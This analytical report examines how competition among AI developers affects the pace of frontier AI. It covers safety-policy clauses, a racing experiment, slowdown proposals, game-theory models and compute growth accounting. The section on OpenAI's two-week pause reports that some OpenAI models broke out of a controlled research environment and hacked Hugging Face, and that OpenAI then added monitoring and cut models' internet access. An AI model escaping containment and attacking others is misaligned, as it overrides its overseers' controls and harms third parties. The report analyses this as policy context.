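OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has a related clause, which allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that it says so publicly and judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Such clauses protect careful companies from less careful competitors, but if every company has one, a single careless release could lower standards across the industry. Companies can also copy each other's precautions. Anthropic points out that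 OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its 2023 policy.

### OpenAI's two-week pause

In July 2026 some of OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI then paused parts of its training for two weeks. In mid-August some of OpenAI's largest training runs were still on hold while the company added closer monitoring and made it harder for models to reach the internet. OpenAI said it also introduced these controls because Astra, then unreleased, posed "critical" cybersecurity risks under the company's own rules.

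The pause probably did OpenAI little commercial harm. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a developer with 27 per cent of the market would fall to about 25 per cent if it lost two weeks of progress, and OpenAI stopped only some of its work. It released Astra the next month. OpenAI was also repairing a fault that could have done it far more harm if it had happened again. It had reason to do that whatever its competitors were doing, so this pause is weak evidence about whether a company would slow down before anything had gone wrong. In November Amodei also disclosed a training delay at Anthropic (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

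### Do people take more risks when a rival does?

The conditional promises assume that one competitor's risk-taking puts pressure on the others. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) studied this with 338 people recruited online, who played in pairs as companies in a technology race. In each round, both players chose either Safe development, which moved them one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Games lasted at least five rounds and nine on average. The player who had gone further at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

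A winner who had made unsafe choices could lose everything. The probability of this loss was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk that differed between groups.

| Maximum risk | Participants | Unsafe choices after round one | Participants from South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% | 69% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% | 23% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% | 43% |

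Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at 90 per cent risk than at 60, and that their taste for gambles would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The 10 per cent group took more risks, but the researchers added it later and its members came from a different mix of countries, so the lower risk may not be the only reason.

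The results about rivals come from unplanned analyses. Among participants who had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe (a log-odds difference of 0.61). That would raise a 50 per cent chance to 65 per cent. Some of this difference may reflect pairs who played aggressively throughout. When the researchers allowed for each pair's general level of risk-taking, the log-odds difference fell to 0.28, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to 57 per cent, and was no longer significant at the 5 per cent level.

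The evidence on falling behind is weaker still, despite the paper's title. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step that a participant was behind raised the log-odds of choosing Unsafe by 0.30 (*p* = 0.048). The estimate falls to 0.24 (*p* = 0.11) if the analysis leaves out the participant's first-round choice. After choosing Unsafe themselves, participants who were ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again than those who were behind.

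Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of competition. The game also rewarded small leads more than the AI market does. In a nine-round game against someone who always chose Safe, a single Unsafe choice would win the whole prize instead of half of it. Even with the maximum risk at 90 per cent, that choice would carry only a 10 per cent chance of losing everything. An AI developer that falls a month behind, by comparison, keeps most of its customers. Participants could also harm only themselves, whereas an AI company's accident can hurt strangers and bring lawsuits. Anthropic's and OpenAI's written policies are better evidence than a game played for £2 of how firms expect to respond to a careless rival.

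### The calls to slow down together

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes the exchange as a sign that each firm would slow down only if the others did.

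In July employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of AI. Fudenberg and Koh put the number of signatories at 1,386. Employees have less reason than executives to impress regulators, but they too asked for a shared limit rather than for their own employer to stop. *We Should Slow Down* (2026) attributes the two leading companies' hurry to market competition and the need to justify their valuations.

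In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) also called for a slowdown. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He feared that a more capable group of agents could do catastrophic damage if it behaved as OpenAI's had in the Hugging Face attack. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about controlling them, but argued that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

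He proposed that developers give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever others did. Limits on speed would depend on an agreement among companies in democratic countries, which would need government support because some forms of coordination raise legal problems. Governments would then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. Within two days, the heads of other large AI companies, including Altman, Hassabis and Musk, had backed him (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*).

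The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also from September, set no limit on speed. In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) said the accord did advocate steps similar to Anthropic's use of outside evaluators. He proposed a law that would require risk assessments, testing and outside evaluators, and limit how fast developers could use AI to build better AI. Developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A developer that produced two such models a year would wait four to six months in total, but progress would slow by less than that because its staff could keep working with the older models. Amodei still considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

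No joint limit has taken effect, so nobody can yet compare the field's pace with and without one.

### Whose interest would a slowdown serve?

David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to President Trump, calls Amodei's strategy regulatory capture. In his view, Anthropic uses fear of AI to get strict rules that only it can easily meet. Kahn reports that Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow the frontier companies and favour smaller ones, for example by exempting firms with low revenue or small training budgets.

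Other parts of Amodei's plan count against the charge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that states should be free to pass stricter safety laws in most areas and that obeying a federal law should not protect AI companies from liability. A company that wanted rules mainly to protect itself would have little reason to ask for either.

A slowdown could still benefit the leading companies as a group. If every developer released models less often, each model would earn money for longer. In Zhang and colleagues' economic model, a cartel releases fewer AI models than two competing firms. Amodei presents coordination as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

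The leaders may therefore want a joint limit because they fear a disaster, because racing is expensive, or both. Either reason would imply that competition makes them go faster than they would jointly choose to. It is less clear whether they meant it. Altman, Hassabis and Musk gave up nothing by endorsing a limit that nobody could yet impose, and Musk had signed the 2023 call for a pause in the same month he founded xAI.

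Commercial sacrifices would be more convincing. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks it has sometimes, but not always, accepted a short-term loss to do the right thing. Amodei's strategy is to lead and so push other companies to copy Anthropic's safety practices, but he concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz objects that this strategy makes competitors race harder too, and that by Amodei's own account a company can set a good example from second place.

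### Why hidden capabilities make agreement harder

Even companies that want to slow down need to know whether their rivals are slowing down too. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh work out how long a firm can hide new models from its rival before restraint breaks down. In the agreement they study, both firms develop only as fast as safety knowledge improves, and each will race forever if it sees the other go faster.

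Suppose safety knowledge improves at half a firm's top speed. A firm that cheats for six months before its rival notices gains a lead equal to three months' work at full speed. The rival then races too, but it can never close that lead because both firms are going as fast as they can. The cheating firm weighs this permanent lead against the risk of disaster.

The size of the risk determines how much delay an agreement can survive. Suppose also that a year of progress at top speed raises a firm's own profits by 65 per cent and cuts its rival's by a third, and that firms discount future profits at 15 per cent a year. Fudenberg and Koh's formulas then give these results:

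| Yearly risk of disaster while AI is ahead of safety knowledge | Longest delay at which both firms keep to the safe speed |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | They race even if each sees the other's progress at once |
| 6% | About 6 months |
| 10% | About 28 months |
| 25% or more | Any delay |

Outside evaluators could shorten the delay by reporting on models that a company hasn't released. Fudenberg and Koh suggest METR, an organisation that tests AI models, for this role. Evaluators at Anthropic could reassure its competitors, which nobody did when Anthropic held back Claude in 2022. Anthropic would need similar reports from inside those companies before it could trust them.

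More openness doesn't always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study a race in which a firm that stops can't start again, and find that each firm would like to be the second to stop. If news of a rival's stop travels slowly enough, both may keep racing until disaster strikes. When firms are also unsure whether the rival is rational, somewhat faster news can make an early stop less likely, because each firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. Only much faster news makes stopping early worthwhile again.

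Both models have only two firms, and both firms know how the risk depends on their progress. But Anthropic rewrote its policy partly because it couldn't tell whether its own models had crossed the thresholds it had set. If companies disagree about what is safe, one may see another's progress clearly and still not know whether the other is cheating or has judged the danger differently.

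## How much of the pace can be put down to rivalry?

Nobody has seen modern AI develop without competition, so rivalry's share of the pace has to be calculated. Researchers can divide the growth of computing among its causes, measure how far the second-best laboratory was behind the best, or model competing laboratories and then remove the competition.

### Dividing up the growth in compute

Economists use growth accounting to divide the growth of an output among its inputs. Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year while the performance a dollar buys rises by a factor of 1.35. Growth factors multiply, but their logarithms add, so cheaper hardware accounts for

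ln 1.35 / ln 4 = 0.30 / 1.39 = 22 per cent

of the growth. The other 78 per cent comes from larger budgets, longer training runs and better use of the chips.

With Epoch AI's current factors of 5 for compute and 1.49 for performance per dollar, hardware's share is 25 per cent, which leaves 75 per cent for everything else. If compute grows only fourfold or as much as sixfold, the limits of Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval, the remainder is 71 or 78 per cent. Epoch AI also estimates that frontier training runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year, which allows a finer division:

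| Source of growth | Factor per year | Share of logarithmic growth |
|---|---|---|
| More performance per dollar | 1.49 | 25% |
| Longer training runs | 1.4 | 21% |
| More money per day of training, and better use of chips | 2.4 | 54% |
| All training compute | 5 | 100% |

Dividing 5 by 1.49 and 1.4 leaves the factor of 2.4. It fits Epoch AI's separate estimate that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, since 1.4 × 2.4 is about 3.4. But the shares change with the period. Performance per dollar hardly improved until the middle of 2024, so for a while budgets and longer runs accounted for nearly all the growth. Performance per dollar then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over.

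Not all of the 75 per cent can be put down to rivalry. A company without competitors would also have raised its spending, because models improved predictably with size and customers paid for them. Rivalry's share depends on how much more slowly a monopolist would have raised its spending. The next table shows the results of three guesses, assuming hardware improved as it actually did. Actual compute grew fivefold a year, or about 15,600-fold in six years.

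| Yearly growth in the monopolist's spending on training | Yearly growth in compute | Time to grow 15,600-fold | Share of growth due to rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.49-fold | 24 years | 75% |
| Twofold | 2.98-fold | 8.8 years | 32% |
| Threefold | 4.47-fold | 6.4 years | 7% |

A monopolist that doubled its spending every year would have reached the same point almost three years later, and one that tripled it about five months later. Neither growth rate is an absurd guess. The two leading laboratories' budgets suggest that revenue matters a great deal. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth of compute spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. Each is a main competitor of the other, so differences in revenue and funding probably explain the gap better than differences in how much they fear competition.

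Rivalry does not explain the trend toward longer training runs very well. A longer run gets more computation from the same chips but delays the release, so a developer afraid of coming second has a reason to buy more chips instead. Epoch AI thinks that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, and expects frontier systems to reach that limit around 2027. Developers would then have to add chips faster or accept slower growth in training compute.

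### How much came from better algorithms?

Researchers also learn to get more out of the compute they have. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, tried to measure this with the published scores of about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a formula in which a model's error *L* depends on its number of adjustable weights *N* and its amount of training text *D*:

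*L* = *A*/*N*ₑ^α + *B*/*D*ₑ^β

*N*ₑ and *D*ₑ are "effective" quantities, equal to the real ones multiplied by factors that grow at a constant rate. If a 2020 model predicts text as well as a larger one from 2018, the formula counts the difference in size as the result of better algorithms, although better training text could also explain it.

Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. From 2014 to 2023, that implies a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency, while compute itself grew about a million-fold. They warn that they never observed this gain directly.

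In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the inventions behind that number. They trained small language models with and without later improvements and compared how much compute each version needed. Multiplying the separate effects predicted a 21.7-fold gain, but the improvements together produced only a 7.9-fold gain because their effects partly overlapped.

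The transformer was the exception to these modest results. Gundlach and colleagues compared it with the LSTM, an older network that reads a passage one word at a time, and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. A modern transformer needed about an eighth as much compute as an LSTM to reach an easy target and a twenty-ninth as much to reach a harder one. They extrapolate that, at the compute budgets of 2023, switching to the transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 350. In logarithmic terms, 88 per cent of the total gain comes from this switch and the later discovery that developers should increase a model's size and its training text in equal proportion. They put the total gain at 3,360-fold, well short of 22,000.

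An invention whose benefit grows with compute has no fixed share of progress, because its share depends on whether the invention or the extra compute is counted first. Suppose a new design is worth a factor of 10 at the old compute budget and 1,000 at a budget a million times larger. Changing both the design and the budget is worth a factor of a billion. If the design changes first, it contributes a factor of 10, which is 11 per cent of the total in logarithms. If the budget grows first, the design contributes a factor of 1,000, or 33 per cent, which is an equally correct answer. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages the contributions over every possible order and here gives 22 per cent.

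Ho and colleagues used Shapley values to attribute 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement in language models to larger models and more data, and 5 to 40 per cent to algorithms. The algorithms' share fell over time, from 41 per cent of the improvement between a 2012 network and a 2016 one to 13 per cent of the improvement between an early transformer and DeepMind's Gopher of 2021.

Even the measured speed of algorithmic progress depends on which model is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only some of their weights for each word. Measured against LSTMs, these models become 63 per cent more efficient every year. Measured against ordinary transformers of the same size, they are always twice as efficient, so the rate of progress is zero.

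If rivalry raised budgets, it also raised the value of the transformer, and a calculation that credits the whole gain to algorithms would leave out this effect. Large budgets can also help researchers find ideas, since an invention like the transformer may look unimpressive in a small test. However, Gundlach and colleagues' evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with scale relies on a long extrapolation. GPT-3 had about 6,000 times as many weights as their largest model, and they acknowledge that more careful tuning might have improved the LSTM's results.

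### How far behind was the runner-up?

A more direct approach is to ask how much later the same capabilities would have arrived if the leading laboratory had not existed. If the others had carried on exactly as they did, the delay would have been the time the runner-up needed to reach the leader's level. The Epoch Capabilities Index has recently risen by 14 points a year, so a 5-point lead corresponds to a delay of about four months (5/14 of a year).

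Epoch AI's dated scores, which run to August 2026, allow a comparison of such predictions with how long rivals actually took. The predicted wait in this table is the leader's margin over the best rival model at the time, divided by 14 points a year. The actual wait ended when another developer released a model that scored at least as high.

| Model | Released | Lead (points) | Predicted wait (months) | Actual wait (months) |
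|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1 | December 2024 | 7.5 | 6.4 | 3.4 |
| OpenAI's o3 | April 2025 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 7.1 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.1 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| Google's Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 4.1 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 1.5 |

The predicted and actual waits both average about three and a half months, but they can differ widely for a particular model. Thirteen reasoning models set a new record in this period, and rivals had matched twelve of them by August 2026. The median wait for those twelve was about three and a half months, and the waits ranged from 16 days to seven months. Some of the variation is noise. For example, Grok 4 came within 0.15 points of o3 after less than three months, a difference well inside the margin of error.

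Leading models used to stay ahead for longer. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 stayed at the top for roughly a year after March 2023, so without OpenAI the field might have been up to a year behind at that time. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top model has changed 17 times since February 2024 and that the median model held the position for about seven weeks. Companies lead for longer than that, because they often replace their own models. In Epoch AI's table, the top reasoning model changed twelve times, but only five of those changes put a different developer in the lead.

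The same method can cover larger groups. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. That gap may understate how far behind the world would be without any American laboratories, because Chinese developers have built on methods that American researchers published and have learned from each American release what was possible.

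Even for one laboratory, the runner-up's lag is only a rough estimate of the delay that the leader's absence would have caused. The delay would be shorter if the leader's researchers, chips and customers had gone to its competitors, or if the runner-up had a better model that it hadn't yet released. It would be longer if the runner-up had learned from the leader.

The lag is a much worse guide to what would happen without competition, since each laboratory also affects how hard the others work. Suppose two laboratories each gain 14 points a year, one trails by 5 points, and the leader disappears. If the other laboratory keeps its pace, it takes about three years and four months to reach the level the leader would have reached in three years. If it relaxes to 10 points a year, it takes about four years and eight months. We can't tell from Epoch AI's scores how much a laboratory would relax,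 because every laboratory in the data had rivals.

### A model of a race still to come

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan calculates how much laboratories would slow down if they stopped racing in a hypothetical future "takeoff period". This period starts when AI can automate the engineering work in machine learning and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three equal laboratories get through it in 18 months if they race, and in 69 months under a common rule that sets one pace for all three and maximises their joint payoff.

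Each laboratory chooses what share of its compute to spend on making AI more capable. Its payoff is

e^(−*H*)·e^(−*rT*)·(*Πp* + *B*)

*H* is the total danger that the laboratories create, and e^(−*H*) is the probability that they avoid a catastrophe. *T* is the number of months the laboratory takes to finish, and *r* is its discount rate, 0.25 per cent a month. *Π* is a commercial prize that one laboratory wins, *p* is this laboratory's chance of winning it, and *B* is what every laboratory keeps if there is no catastrophe.

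Apart from impatience, a laboratory has two reasons to go faster than the common rule. The first is competition for the prize. A year's head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against any one rival by 2.5, so being a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals raises its chance of winning from one in three to 55 per cent. The second is an externality. A catastrophe would ruin all three laboratories, but each considers only its own loss, a third of the total.

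Gan compares these incentives through the value of a month, *V*, which is how much one more month of delay would reduce *H*. Under the common rule, the laboratories keep slowing down as long as *V* is at least *r*, or 0.25 per cent. A racing laboratory accepts another month only if

*V* ≥ *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π* = 0.75% + 7.5% ≈ 8.3%

*N* is the number of laboratories, *κ* measures how much a head start matters, and *π* is the prize's share of everything at stake, which Gan sets at one half. The value of delay needed to persuade a racing laboratory to wait is 33 times the value needed under the common rule.

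The 18 months is an assumption taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as is the 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at that speed. Gan also assumed that racing laboratories would put half their compute into research, then picked the value of *κ* that makes this their best choice. Impatience and the externality explain only 0.75 of the 8.3 per cent, so the rest had to come from the contest. The model therefore shows how strong commercial rivalry would have to be for laboratories to race this fast despite so much danger, but it can't show that rivalry is strong.

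The model does give 69 months, but only if the laboratories cut research to 0.06 per cent of their compute, which is hard to imagine. If the rule can delay them by at most a year, they finish in 30 months. Halving *κ* also lengthens the race itself, from 18 months to 29.

Removing each force separately shows how much of the difference comes from the contest. Gan gives the takeoff period for every case except the one without the externality, for which the paper's formula for arrival times gives 37 months.

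| Forces at work | Compute spent on research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and externality | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Externality only | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest before the externality adds 37 months to the takeoff period, or 72 per cent of the total difference of 51 months. Removing it after the externality adds 32 months, or 63 per cent. The average of the two orders is 68 per cent.

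The order of removal matters much more for the chance of catastrophe. The contest accounts for 91 per cent of the difference if it is removed first and 39 per cent if it is removed second. A laboratory that counts only a third of the danger gives three times as much weight to any private gain from speed, including a better chance of the prize. The contest therefore adds 7.5 percentage points to the required value of a month while this externality is present, but only 2.5 points once it is removed.

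Gan's average share for the contest is 65 per cent, or 44 per cent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75. Both figures are shares of the difference in catastrophe risk, so they don't measure how much of the speed rivalry causes. In the 25 per cent case, the common rule takes about 48 months, and the contest's average share of the added time also happens to be about 44 per cent.

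The contest's share disappears if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 per cent, because impatience and the externality are then enough to push laboratories past half their compute without any prize. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10 per cent. Those researchers weren't asked to assume a full-speed takeoff, which would probably have raised their estimates, but the answer still depends heavily on a probability nobody knows.

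The model also helps to explain why the runner-up's lag is a poor measure of the effect of competition as a whole. If one laboratory alone cuts its research to 0.06 per cent, the other two reduce theirs from 50 to 35 per cent and, by the same formula, finish in 20 months. Losing one laboratory's effort therefore adds two months, while a rule that binds all three adds 51. With only two laboratories from the start, the race takes 28 months, mainly because each laboratory has fewer rivals to beat and counts half the danger instead of a third.

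The model's most serious omission for judging the past is any effect of rivalry on budgets. In the model, every laboratory's compute doubles every six months whatever the laboratory does, and revenue from customers does not affect its choices.

### What sped up progress in 2024?

In the best-supported published judgements, researchers attribute the field's acceleration to a technique. Epoch AI found that the top score on its index rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the two before, and dates the change to April 2024. METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete began rising 40 per cent faster in October 2024. In a longer report, Epoch AI calls the acceleration clear and links it to reasoning models, but warns that it may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check.

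The timing doesn't match perfectly, because the first reasoning models came out five months after the estimated change on the index. Still, the growth of training compute did not speed up similarly, so bigger training budgets can't easily explain the acceleration.

Rivalry could have sped up progress by making reasoning models arrive earlier. At rates of 14 points a year with these models and 6 without, each month's delay in finding the technique would have set the field back by about two-thirds of a point, or 17 days of progress at the faster rate. If OpenAI had not found it and another developer had done so six months later, the field would now be about three and a half months behind.

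Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer saved a factor of about 7 in compute, with a wide interval of 3 to 46, and equate this with nearly two years of algorithmic progress. The field's delay without it could have been shorter. With compute growing fivefold a year, developers could have made up a factor of 7 in about 15 months, if they could afford to sustain that growth. But Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer's advantage was much larger at the compute budgets of later years, which would have made the delay longer.

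Judgements about particular laboratories are vaguer and often come from people with a stake in the answer. Amodei guessed that Anthropic gave the world a few extra months by holding back Claude. That is close to how far a runner-up usually trails the leader, but his guess covers only one company's decision while its competitors were still racing.
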